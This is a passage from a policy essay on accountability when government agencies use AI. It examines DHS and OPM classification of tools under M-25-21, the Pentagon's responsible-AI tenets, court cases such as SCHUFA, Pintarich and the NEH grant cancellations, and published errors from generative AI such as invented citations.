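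For most of the 46, the department reasoned that the software only supports a decision and is not a principal basis for it. ELITE, a tool made by Palantir, helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department said ELITE's outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and that no decision with significant effects on individuals rests mainly on them.

The department made the argument more bluntly under the Biden administration, when the equivalent category was "rights-impacting" AI. It kept some tools out of that category because a human reviewed their output, according to Just Security, a law and policy site.

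This reasoning is circular in practice. Suppose the benefits office says that its caseworker makes the final decision on every refusal, so the software's draft is not a principal basis for it. If the software is reclassified on that ground, M-25-21 no longer requires the office to test it, train the caseworker to use it, or monitor the results. She might approve each draft in 40 seconds, and nobody would be required to check. The office has avoided the safeguards by claiming that she reviews the drafts properly, but those safeguards could have shown whether the claim was true.

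Emily Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls the department's defence a fallacy. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026), she argues that people cannot review an output independently once they have seen it, because the software has already selected and framed what they see. Her best example is a border surveillance tower whose software looks for people, vehicles and animals, determines whether it has found a person, and alerts agents. The department keeps the tower out of the high-impact category on the grounds that the software "merely alerts" agents to things it has learned to recognise. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts in effect control where the department sends armed officers.

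She is persuasive about the tower. An agent who responds to an alert can see whether it was false, but he can't review the cases in which someone was in the tower's view and it sent no alert. But her general argument goes too far. An official can't unsee a search result either, and M-25-21 covers outputs that are a principal basis for a decision, which is a stricter test than having some influence on it. Her claim that the department has declined to class its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact is also too broad. Mobile Fortify has that label, and Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counts 35 law enforcement uses that have it.

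The department updated its inventory in July, months after the deadline, and filled in most of the missing information about safeguards. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several other changes:

- Customs and Border Protection took an identity app for travellers out of the high-impact category without giving a reason, and erased what it had previously written about the app's safeguards.
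- The department also downgraded a database of visa applicants, but explained that officers use it as an advanced search tool.
- ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", although it had been operating since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard fields, which had all read "in-progress". M-25-21 exempts small, short pilots from the minimum practices.
- The Transportation Security Administration moved a screening tool up into the high-impact category and described how it manages the risks.

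Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, called the upgrade the one place where the inventory "got more honest". He thought the identity app might be the most troubling entry, because the agency had done the work and then deleted the evidence. The downgrades most need an explanation, because they remove every other duty to explain.

The inventory itself can also be wrong. In January, ICE listed a translation tool used in immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but in July it gave a start date of June 2025. An earlier audit by the department's inspector general found that the department had limited evidence of why it considered its use of AI consistent with federal requirements, and no formal process for validating the data it reported, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*.

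### The personnel office's test for hiring tools

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, makes a more careful version of the argument. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memo to agency heads dated 27 August, Kupor (2026) advises that many uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. These include drafting job announcements and, under certain conditions, screening résumés or summarising candidates.

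Kupor, OPM's director, writes that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a use from the safeguards. The official must independently review the applicant's documents, and that review must supply the reason for the decision. If officials in practice approve what the software suggests, its output is a principal basis for the decision "notwithstanding the nominal review step", and the agency must apply the safeguards. For recommendations about which applicants to reject or refer, the official must also record an independent conclusion that cites the application and doesn't merely restate the software's reasons.

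This test is much better than asking whether a person was involved, but an agency that meets it will save less time than it might expect. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and an official needs ten minutes to read each application, or about 67 hours. If software highlights the relevant lines and she still considers the whole application, she might need six minutes each, or 40 hours. If she reads only the software's summary, she could finish in less than seven hours, but most of that saving would come from skipping the review on which the exemption depends.

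OPM wants to cut its current average hiring time from 87 days to 80, according to *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a blog post by its chief information officer, Starr. He thinks agencies have been "overly cautious" about the high-impact label because an employee who tries something new risks accusations of misusing AI, while the benefits go to others. He has a point, since excessive caution also hurts a manager who can't fill a post. But the same incentives could lead a manager with a hiring target to accept a sparse record of review.

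The agency also decides for itself whether its tool is high-impact. OPM supplies model wording for the decision, with blanks for the tool's name and the facts of the workflow, and says the agency should reconsider if tests or audits show that the review isn't working as documented. But M-25-21's monitoring requirements no longer apply once a tool loses the high-impact label, so fewer people may be looking for that evidence. OPM partly makes up for this by requiring that each hiring action remain auditable, and it plans to cover AI in its own oversight of agencies' hiring. An applicant cannot sue under the memo, which states that it creates no enforceable rights.

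In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions. His main worry was that tools could assess and recommend candidates, which would clearly affect who gets the job, and still not be covered by the safeguards.

### One official who can waive any requirement

In September 2026 Homeland Security put a revised AI directive into effect. The department's chief AI officer can waive any of its requirements, including its bans on particular uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. One of those bans covers improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. The same month, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would enable monitoring of a million people.

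Bowman argued that a rule that includes a power to waive it is not a rule. He also criticised the waiver power because it involves no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date.

However, waivers must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy", so the officer presumably still has to follow M-25-21's procedure to waive one of its minimum practices. The department's own additional bans have less protection. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts this requirement will help much, because a competent officer could write a justification that explains away any conflict with other policies.

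The directive shows that a document's form may matter little. Its bans are formal and written, but if one official inside the department can lift them without telling anyone outside, they come close to being norms. If the head of the benefits office could privately cancel a requirement for two reviewers, a claimant would be no better off than under an informal custom, except that a court or journalist might later obtain the written waiver. The directive is only weeks old, so there is little evidence of how the official will use this power.

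### The Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets

A 2021 US Defense Department memo is a fairly clear example of a norm. It sets out six tenets for developing AI responsibly, which include oversight, verification and continued monitoring. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, says the memo is "not a department instruction" in the NPR story *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ).

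On 14 October 2026, GAO published a review, directed by Czyz, of how the department had followed the tenets. GAO surveyed ten officials about ten of the more than 300 projects in development. Some of the projects identify battlefield targets, while others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. Most officials reported at least first steps towards following the tenets. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

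The department had also let the support for the tenets run down. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) gives the main figures:

- The division responsible for the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.
- The department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI by April 2026.
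- A working council on responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI.

Nobody seems to have decided to abandon the tenets. The staff had other work, the meetings stopped, and four parts of the department ran into problems they thought colleagues could have helped with. When the council met again, it still had no charter setting out its purpose or how often it should meet. GAO warned that it was "at risk of lapsing again". The flood agency lost its check on stuck gauges in a similar way, but at the department senior officials were also pushing for speed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

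The norm still had some effect. The department completed 35 of the 64 tasks, and most of the surveyed projects had taken some steps without a formal instruction. The department also agreed to write a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being restructured, which makes the staffing promise harder to believe.

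Ten projects are too few to establish a general failure rate. Even if GAO had picked them at random from a large number, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) describes the projects as selected cases. Some were also at an early stage, so a project without aligned requirements today might have them before anyone uses it.

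Weapons projects are also a poor guide to reviewing a page about flood risk. A team that builds a targeting system may spend years testing it and keep the results secret, whereas the flood agency publishes something new every Monday that anyone can read. The tenets cover the design and testing of a whole system, but the analyst has to check one page before ten o'clock. The effect of empty posts and cancelled meetings might still carry over, because a civilian agency can likewise lose the people who maintain a norm.

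### The SCHUFA judgment

The best evidence for rules that an outsider can enforce comes from a German loan dispute, described in the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after the credit-scoring company SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

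This is close to Homeland Security's argument about ELITE. If only the lender decides, SCHUFA makes no automated decision, so the GDPR doesn't require it to explain the logic of one. The lender would have to explain the score to OQ but couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

The court rejected this division of roles. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern about a "risk of circumventing Article 22" if the score counted only as a preparatory step. The court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, stresses that this factual finding made the score a decision.

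The court therefore based its judgment on what happened to people with low scores, however the companies described their roles. A court could likewise ask how often a benefits office's caseworkers depart from the software's draft, and an answer of one time in a thousand would hurt the office's case. A low override rate can also mean that the software is accurate, but the inference would still be reasonable, because Article 22 concerns whether a decision rests on automated processing, not whether the software is right.

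The judgment is limited as evidence about human review because the court did not examine how long any bank employee spent on an application or whether a more careful employee would have made a difference. It also did not define how strongly a lender must rely on a score. A bank that rejected 70% of applicants with low scores could therefore argue that its staff were exercising judgment, and another court would have to decide.

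Enforcement was also slow. OQ complained to the regional data protection authority in October 2018, and it rejected her complaint in June 2020. She went to court, and the ruling from Luxembourg came in December 2023, more than five years after her complaint. She still hadn't won, because the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law validly allowed this kind of scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons. She could bring the case only because she knew a lender had turned her down.

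### How rules and norms fail differently

No document recorded that the flood agency's analysts had stopped checking for stuck gauges. M-25-21 did not keep Copilot under its safeguards, but it made the Energy Department's relabelling visible. The earlier label remained in a version of the inventory that the department had already published, so a reporter could compare the two versions and ask why the label had changed. OMB could also request the written determination.

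This difference has exceptions. The Pentagon's lapses are now public because a Senate report led GAO to review them. An auditor can therefore reconstruct how a norm lapsed if someone with enough authority asks. Customs and Border Protection gave no reason for downgrading its identity app, so the record shows what it did but not why. A rule leaves a useful record only if it requires the agency to give a reason and stops it from deleting what it wrote before.

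Agencies also sometimes break rules. Robodebt raised debts for years on a basis that benefit law did not allow. Congress required agencies by statute to publish AI inventories, but auditors found most of the early ones incomplete or inaccurate. In 2023 GAO recommended that twelve agencies fully carry out the AI requirements in federal law, policy and guidance. Of the agencies that engaged with M-25-21, however, several found it easier to decide that a use fell outside the definition than to break the rule openly or ask for a waiver.

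The agency that would benefit from an exemption usually decides whether it qualifies. SCHUFA also argued that a rule did not apply to it, but a court made the final decision and ruled against it. American taxpayers can likewise ask a court to strike out certain penalties that no supervisor approved in writing. Under M-25-21, the agency decides first, and an outsider who disagrees has to persuade the agency's chief AI officer or OMB to reconsider.

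Lawmakers could make a rule harder to escape by tying it to a fact that nobody can easily dispute. An office can argue over whether a draft was "a principal basis for the refusal", but its own logs record whether software wrote the first draft. A rule based on that record would apply to every refusal the software drafted, however confidently the office described its caseworkers. It would also apply when a caseworker had spent an hour with the file and rewritten the refusal from scratch, so the office would spend some of its time proving things about cases that had plainly been reviewed well.

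## Who answers for a published output that nobody approved

An agency's log can show that software wrote a page and that nobody opened it before release, but those facts don't determine who has to answer for it. After Thursday's flood, the agency whose timer had released an unchecked page could correct it, apologise, or compensate or discipline somebody. It could do any of these without the others.

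Several public bodies have had to make these choices since 2025, after publishing text or images with errors that came, or probably came, from generative AI. Reporters and academics found most of the errors. Public accounts usually name an organisation and a spokesperson, but rarely anyone who approved the published version.

### A wind map with invented towns

In January 2026 the US National Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast map for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on social media. The map showed a 10% chance of high winds at "Orangeotild" and lighter gusts at "Whata Bod". Neither place exists, Mellen reported in the Washington Post (*‘Whata Bod’*). The service confirmed that a local office had used AI to make the base map, the background for the forecast.

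It is unclear what review the map should have had. The service told the Post that it doesn't commonly use AI for public content but doesn't prohibit it. John Sokich, who retired in 2025 after 45 years there, said that its policy is to label experimental products and that it has a rigorous process for testing products before they become operational. He thought the missing label was "just an oversight". Staff may not have applied the policy because they didn't think of a background picture as a new product.

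The office posted the map on a Saturday and deleted it on Monday, the day the Post asked about it. A spokeswoman said the office had corrected the map "quickly", but two days is most of a wind forecast's useful life. She didn't name anyone who had approved the map, and Mellen mentions no disciplinary action.

The harm was probably small, since the winds were mild and residents know the names of their towns. Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, doubts that the service would use generative AI for a forecast that directly affects public safety. He may be right, but if nothing prohibits such use, it depends on the judgment of whoever is on duty. The previous November, the service's office in Rapid City, South Dakota, had posted a forecast image with misspelt place names and the Google Gemini logo, though the service did not confirm that AI had made it.

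### Reports with invented sources

South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in late April 2026 because some of its sources did not exist. The civil rights group Article One said in a letter, cited by the news site iAfrica, that at least six of the 67 works in the bibliography were invented. The newspaper News24 found that some of the journals were fictitious too. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that AI had generated the citations and nobody had properly verified them. He promised "consequence management" for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance. His statement suggests that somebody had the job of checking the policy, but it does not establish whether that person skipped the bibliography or didn't think it was part of the job.

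The US government responded very differently to a similar problem. In May 2025 a commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that it cited studies that didn't exist, including one credited to an epidemiologist who said she hadn't written it. The Washington Post then found the marker "oaicite" in some of the web addresses, which often indicates that text came from ChatGPT. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the errors "formatting issues", and a corrected version appeared within hours. She was answering for a report she presumably hadn't written, and she didn't explain how it came to cite studies that didn't exist.

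The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) admitted that it cited invented sources in two threat reports from 2025. iAfrica, citing Der Spiegel, reports that researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German public university, found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of them were incorrect. Chiara Gallese, who researches AI law and data ethics, blamed the agency's process, which she said had no mandatory verification step and no clear rule for using AI.

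Invented sources are among the easiest errors for a reviewer to catch. A search for the title will usually show whether a source exists, so the reviewer doesn't have to judge a prediction or understand the model. At five minutes each, checking all 67 South African sources would have taken less than six hours, and checking ENISA's 492 footnotes would have taken 41 hours. Checking a random 50 of ENISA's footnotes would have taken about four hours, and the sample would have had a 94% chance of including at least one of the 26 bad ones. The evidence that people struggle to oversee algorithms therefore doesn't excuse these agencies, which needed someone whose job included opening the sources.

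### Reports that governments bought

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte A$440,000 to review the system that automates penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. Academics found references to papers that didn't exist, and Deloitte later confirmed that generative AI had led to errors in the footnotes and reference list. The first version also contained an invented quotation from a judgment in the Robodebt litigation. Both Deloitte and the department, which published the report, could have checked it before publication. The corrected version disclosed that the AI tool ran on the department's cloud system, under its licence.

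Press accounts conflict on the size of Deloitte's refund. iAfrica reported that Deloitte returned $290,000 of the $440,000 fee. The $290,000 figure is almost certainly a mistake. A$440,000 was worth about US$290,000 at the time, so the figure looks like the whole fee converted into US dollars. The department described the refund as the final instalment under the contract, which would be only part of the fee.

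In Canada, Deloitte used generative AI on a 526-page health workforce report for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, and a local newspaper, The Independent, found fake citations in it. Deloitte corrected the citations and reissued the report. More usefully, the Canadian government changed its requests for proposals in response. According to iAfrica, they now make bidders disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning" and let the government assess the risks before or after awarding the work.

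A department learns from a disclosure that it needs to check for invented sources, but the disclosure doesn't oblige anyone there to do so. A department that hires consultants because it lacks staff may also have nobody free to read 526 pages.

### A football match that never happened

The most serious personal consequence followed a report that police had written to inform a decision by other officials. In October 2025 Birmingham's safety advisory group, which brings together the council, the police and other services, barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa. The group relied partly on a West Midlands Police report that mentioned trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, which had never taken place.

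The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told a committee of MPs that the error came from a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to the committee to apologise after learning that the error came from Microsoft Copilot. Days later the police inspectorate criticised the force's handling of the intelligence, the home secretary told Parliament that she had lost confidence in him, and he retired.

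Copilot was not the only reason he lost his job. The inspectorate found confirmation bias and other inaccuracies in the force's case for the ban, and MPs were also angry about the wrong answers he had given them. But he could have avoided at least one of those answers if the force had recorded where each claim came from. The local police and crime commissioner, not the home secretary, had the power to dismiss him. The supporters got an apology in Parliament two months after the match.

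### Correction, apology, repayment and punishment

| Publication | Correction | Explanation or apology | Repayment | Known personal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wind map | Post deleted and map replaced | Spokeswoman acknowledged AI error | None reported | None reported |
| South African AI policy | Draft withdrawn | Minister blamed unverified AI citations | None reported | Minister promised action against staff |
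| US children's health report | New version within hours | Press secretary blamed "formatting issues" | None reported | None reported |
| ENISA threat reports | None reported | Agency admitted the errors | None reported | None reported |
| Deloitte, Australia | New version | Deloitte confirmed AI errors | Part of the fee | None reported |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | New version | Deloitte corrected citations | None reported | None reported |
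| West Midlands Police report | None before the match | Chief constable apologised to MPs | None reported | Chief constable retired |

Correction is common because it is easy and quickly ends the embarrassment. It does least for people who have already acted on the error. If the flood agency corrects the county's rating on Thursday afternoon, the family's car will still be under water. If the agency quietly overwrites the page without keeping the old version, the family will also find it harder to show what they read.

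In these cases, only the government that had paid for the report got money back. The Australian department could withhold or recover payment under its contract with Deloitte, but a jobseeker who had relied on the report had no such contract and no obvious claim.

A government can also punish the wrong person. If South Africa disciplines a junior researcher who pasted in the citations, the official who allowed one afternoon for quality assurance may escape notice. Green's objection to blaming police officers for a face-matching system that their chief had adopted applies here. But if an agency never disciplines anyone, its staff have little reason to open the sources next time. A fair inquiry would first have to establish who knew that AI had written the text, who had time to check it, and who could have stopped it. Few of the public accounts include any of this information.

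### When an official's act is the minister's

The law often treats an official's act as the act of a minister who knew nothing about it. In Britain this is called the *Carltona* principle, after a 1943 case. The wartime government had requisitioned a food company's factory, and a senior official had signed the notice. The company argued that the minister had to consider the matter personally. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that the official's decision was legally the minister's, because ministers have far too many functions to carry out themselves.

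Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, tied this to accountability. The minister has to answer to Parliament for what officials do under his authority, and for giving an important matter to someone too junior to handle it. The principle therefore attributes the decision to the minister even though he didn't make it himself.

A statute can require a particular official to consider a case personally. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from prison in the 1970s because a junior minister had signed the order for his detention. The law required the secretary of state to consider his case personally.

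*Carltona* concerned a human official, and it doesn't obviously extend to software. It seems fair to make a minister answer for an official partly because he can train her, ask her for reasons and move her to another job. One could reply that software never acts alone. The flood agency's manager set the timer, so he arguably decided in advance to release every page that nobody stopped. The release would then be his act, and through him the agency's. This seems like common sense, but his decision, like a signed risk acceptance, would cover pages that didn't exist when he made it.

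Parliament has avoided the problem for British benefits. Under section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, a computer can make a decision that the secretary of state would otherwise make, if one of his officers is responsible for the computer's operation. That officer answers for how the computer runs and need not have seen the claimant's letter.

### *Pintarich*: a letter without a decision

An Australian case shows what can happen when the law has no such provision. Mr Pintarich owed income tax and interest on it, and asked the tax office to waive the interest. In December 2014 an officer entered details into a system for producing standard letters. The resulting letter offered to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 by the end of January, which it described as including estimated interest. Mr Pintarich paid on time. The tax office then told him he still owed the interest.

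In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Mr Pintarich argued that a letter from Australia's tax office was a decision to waive the rest of what he owed. The officer involved testified that he had made no such decision and hadn't seen the letter before it went out. Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court accepted the tax office's case. They held that a decision normally requires both a conclusion that someone reaches through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but no one had reached the conclusion it expressed, so there was no decision for Mr Pintarich to enforce.

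Justice Kerr dissented. He pointed out that departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, often with no person involved until somebody asked for a review, so the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". He would have considered the circumstances in which the letter was produced and whether an official with the power to decide had deliberately issued something that looked like a decision. If so, in his view, the agency shouldn't be able to disown it by proving that the official had been thinking of something else.

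I find the dissent more convincing on fairness. Mr Pintarich could read the letter but could not know what the officer had in mind, or whether the officer had read it. The tax office chose the template and the system, so it was better placed to prevent the mistake. The majority reasonably worried that a typing error could otherwise bind the public to give up a large sum. They also thought such facts were unlikely to recur often. The High Court refused permission to appeal.

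The ruling's logic can also hurt an agency. Suppose the water agency's software refuses the homeowner's grant and nobody looks at her application. If a decision needs a mental process, she could argue that the agency has never decided her application and still must do so. But a court might equally find that there is no decision to review. Some Australian statutes prevent this argument. The Migration Act, for example, treats a computer program's decision as the minister's own if the minister has arranged for the program to make it.

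### Germany: no name, but always an authority

German law deals with these problems in advance. Section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act, added in 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the decision leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. If a law allowed it, a German agency could use software alone to refuse a grant because the applicant's income exceeds a fixed limit. The section wouldn't allow this for a grant that required officials to judge whose house most needed raising.

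Under section 37, a written administrative act must normally identify the authority that issued it and carry the signature or printed name of its head, a deputy or someone authorised to act for them. If the authority issued the act with the help of automatic equipment, it can omit both the signature and the name. The act must still identify the authority, and a written act that doesn't is void under section 44.

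A German homeowner can therefore always find out which authority to challenge, but perhaps not which official to ask. She can't tell from a missing name whether an official read her file, because the exemption also covers letters that a computer merely printed after an official had decided. The exemption dates from 1976, four decades before section 35a.

The act also sometimes lets authorities skip the usual hearing or statement of reasons for automated acts. In return, section 24 requires an authority that uses automatic equipment to take account of relevant facts that the applicant supplies and the automated process would miss. This duty probably helps the homeowner more than a printed name would. If she writes that last year's income included a one-off insurance payment, a person or a system has to consider it.

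German law also separates the state's liability from the official's. Under Article 34 of the constitution, the state generally pays when an official breaches a duty owed to a member of the public. It can recover the money from the official only if the breach was intentional or grossly negligent. An official who approves a faulty letter after a hurried check would usually owe nothing.

The German provisions apply only to administrative acts, which settle an individual case and have direct legal effect. A flood rating for a county isn't one, so the provisions would not require a name on the flood page or prohibit software from issuing the rating where officials had discretion.

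### US publications: a signature for some, a review duty for others

The regulations of the Office of the Federal Register require agency documents published in the US government's official journal to carry a signature and the signing official's name and title. If the dam agency repealed its siren rule, the campsite owner could look up the repeal and see who signed it.

The signature doesn't prove that the official read the text, and courts are reluctant to ask. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of questioning a cabinet secretary about how closely he had studied the record before making a decision. American judges normally presume that officials did their job properly unless there is strong evidence of bad faith, so an official who signed a rule drafted by a model would rarely have to say whether she had read it. In *Pintarich*, by contrast, an officer's account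 of his own thinking decided the case.

A report, web page or social media post needs no such signature, because it usually doesn't go through the Federal Register. The main general requirements for these come from the Information Quality Act, a short provision that Congress put into a spending law in December 2000. It required OMB to write guidelines on the quality, objectivity, utility and integrity of information that agencies give to the public, and required agencies to let affected people seek corrections.

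OMB's 2002 guidelines require every US agency to have a process for reviewing the quality of information before releasing it. Their wording is broad enough to cover a forecast or a report with a bibliography, whether a person or a machine wrote it. However, the guidelines don't require a person to check each item, and an agency could try to meet them with automated tests.

The courts have declined to enforce the act for people who complain about errors. In the leading case, *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a trade group wanted the data behind official advice that eating less salt lowers blood pressure. A federal appeals court held that the act instructs OMB and the agencies but "creates no legal rights in any third parties", so it gives readers no right to accurate information. In *Harkonen v. Department of Justice* (2015), another appeals court upheld the department's refusal to correct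 a press release about a drug company executive, because OMB's guidelines allow agencies to exclude press releases from the correction process. An agency might try a similar argument about a map on social media.

Suppose a federal agency ran the flood page. A resident could ask it to correct Monday's rating, and the agency would have to deal with her request. Under OMB's 2019 guidance, the agency should answer within 120 days, so the river could go down before she heard back. If the agency refused, she could appeal within the agency but would probably lose in court. The review duty is much closer to a norm, in terms of who can enforce it, than its place in a statute suggests.

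She would also struggle to get compensation. In a case much like that of the jammed river gauge, several fishermen drowned in November 1980 in a storm off Massachusetts that the National Weather Service had not predicted. The wind sensor on a weather buoy had broken, and the service had not repaired it. After a trial established what had gone wrong, the judge ordered the government to pay the families, but in *Brown v. United States* (1986) an appeals court reversed the award. It held that forecasting and maintaining the instruments involved policy choices, for which the government keeps its immunity from lawsuits.

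### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

Cancelling a grant is a decision about particular people, so it is easier to challenge than a forecast. The fullest American ruling so far on responsibility for a language model's output concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. Over three days in April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million.

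*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes how this happened. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two DOGE employees with no experience of awarding grants, met the NEH's leaders on 12 March. The NEH's staff had already rated grants for their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. To find more grants related to DEI, Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of those that staff had marked "not applicable" and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin each answer with yes or no and stay under 120 characters.

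He didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT would interpret it. The words "at all" in his prompt also favoured a yes. The projects ChatGPT classed as DEI included a plan to digitise old Boston Pops concerts, a museum exhibition about whaling, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and a study of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes. It gave only a sentence or so of rationale for each. Neither man read the grant applications. Reading all 1,477 on the cancellation lists, at half an hour each, would have taken the two of them about nine weeks, but they sent the notices within three weeks.

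In the same case, Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, reviewed the lists without knowing that ChatGPT had supplied many of the reasons. On 1 April he emailed Fox that a grant should continue if the stated reason showed no connection with DEI, but acknowledged that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. McDonald did not perform human review as defined here, because he had no power to change or stop the result.

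Yet the notices ended with the typed signature "/s/ Michael McDonald", which he testified he hadn't typed. DOGE staff drafted the notices and sent them from an address outside the agency. The signature would have misled a grantee who wanted to know who had cancelled her funding.

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. The cancellations punished viewpoints, in breach of the First Amendment, and classified grants by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics, in breach of equal protection. They were also outside DOGE's powers, since Congress had given authority over grants to the NEH's chairperson and none to DOGE. The third ground is the most relevant to sign-off. The judge considered who had made the choice, rather than whose name was on the letters, and found that those people had no authority to make it. *Carltona* wouldn't have helped the government, because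 it covers officials who act under a minister's authority, whereas here outsiders gave the orders and the agency's head complied.

The court attributed 1,057 of the cancellations to DEI alone. Ascher says DOGE adopted ChatGPT's outputs as the basis for all of the more than 1,400 cancellations, which goes further than the court did. DOGE also used keyword searches and NEH staff ratings, and treated grants as suspect simply because the Biden administration had awarded them.

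### Why the court refused to blame the tool

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. The judge compared this argument to a comedy character's excuse for her behaviour, "The devil made me do it", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", as quoted in WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026).

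She reasoned, in a passage Ascher quotes, that DOGE chose the tool, wrote the prompt, set the test that each grant had to pass, and then adopted ChatGPT's answers as its reasons. The classifications were therefore "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". Fox also defended some of them under oath, which probably supported her conclusion. He agreed, for example, that a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI because it focused on a single race.

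This reasoning should defeat most attempts to blame a model for a decision that officials asked it to help with. It is less clear how far it applies to content that nobody wanted or noticed. The Missoula office chose a tool and asked for a map, but didn't ask for "Whata Bod" and presumably never adopted it as a place name. A court could still attribute the map to the agency because the agency published it, but the court would have a harder time finding the kind of intention that made the grant cancellations unconstitutional. A careless agency could therefore be responsible for a text without having broken any law that a reader can enforce.

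The ruling also comes from a single trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it. On the day of the decision, it was unclear whether the government would appeal, WTOP News reported. The scholarly societies that brought the case had their own appeal set for a hearing on 29 May 2026, but it concerned the closure of NEH offices and programmes, according to ACLS's *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding*.

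The judge ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but, according to The Spokesman-Review, did not require it to pay the grants immediately. The plaintiffs had sued Fox and Cavanaugh in their official capacities, so the order bound the government and did not require either man to pay anything.

### Being liable and having to explain

An institution can lose a case without anyone explaining what happened, and it may owe nothing even when someone explains everything. In *Pintarich*, the tax officer's candid account of how the letter came about won the case for his employer. In *Brown*, the families learned about the broken sensor but received no compensation.

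The grants case produced liability and an explanation, but the explanation took almost a year of litigation. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record. None of them mentioned ChatGPT, the keyword searches or DOGE's part in choosing the grants. After the judge ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* adds that McDonald had set messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to auto-delete within days. The plaintiffs asked for sanctions over the lost messages.

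Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald then had to answer questions under oath on video. The government tried to keep the recordings off the internet, but the judge refused, partly because they showed public officials discussing their official conduct. Two of them faced no damages, and for them this was probably the heaviest consequence of the case.

Readers of a faulty report or forecast can seldom force anyone to explain it in this way, because their claims rarely reach the exchange of evidence, if they have a claim at all. They depend on a legislator, an auditor or a reporter to ask, and on the agency to know the answer. Guildford gave MPs a wrong account of a football match because his force had not told him where the claim came from. The head of the flood agency would be in a similar position on Thursday. Legally, the page would probably count as her agency's act, and she might have to appear before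 a committee of the legislature. But if the system recorded only "status: released", she could tell the committee when the page went out but very little about why the county's rating was "low".

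## What a named sign-off would change

A rule requiring a recorded, named approver for every published output would let the head of the flood agency tell the legislature on Thursday whom to ask about the county's rating. How much the name would help depends on what the approver had to do before signing off, and on whether the rule also covers pages that nobody looked at.

### Oregon's requirement

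Oregon adopted something close to such a rule for AI-generated material on 16 June 2026. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) defines human review as complete when a responsible person confirms that an output is factually correct, appropriate for its use and something they are willing to stand behind. The review includes approving the release, and before doing so the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that."

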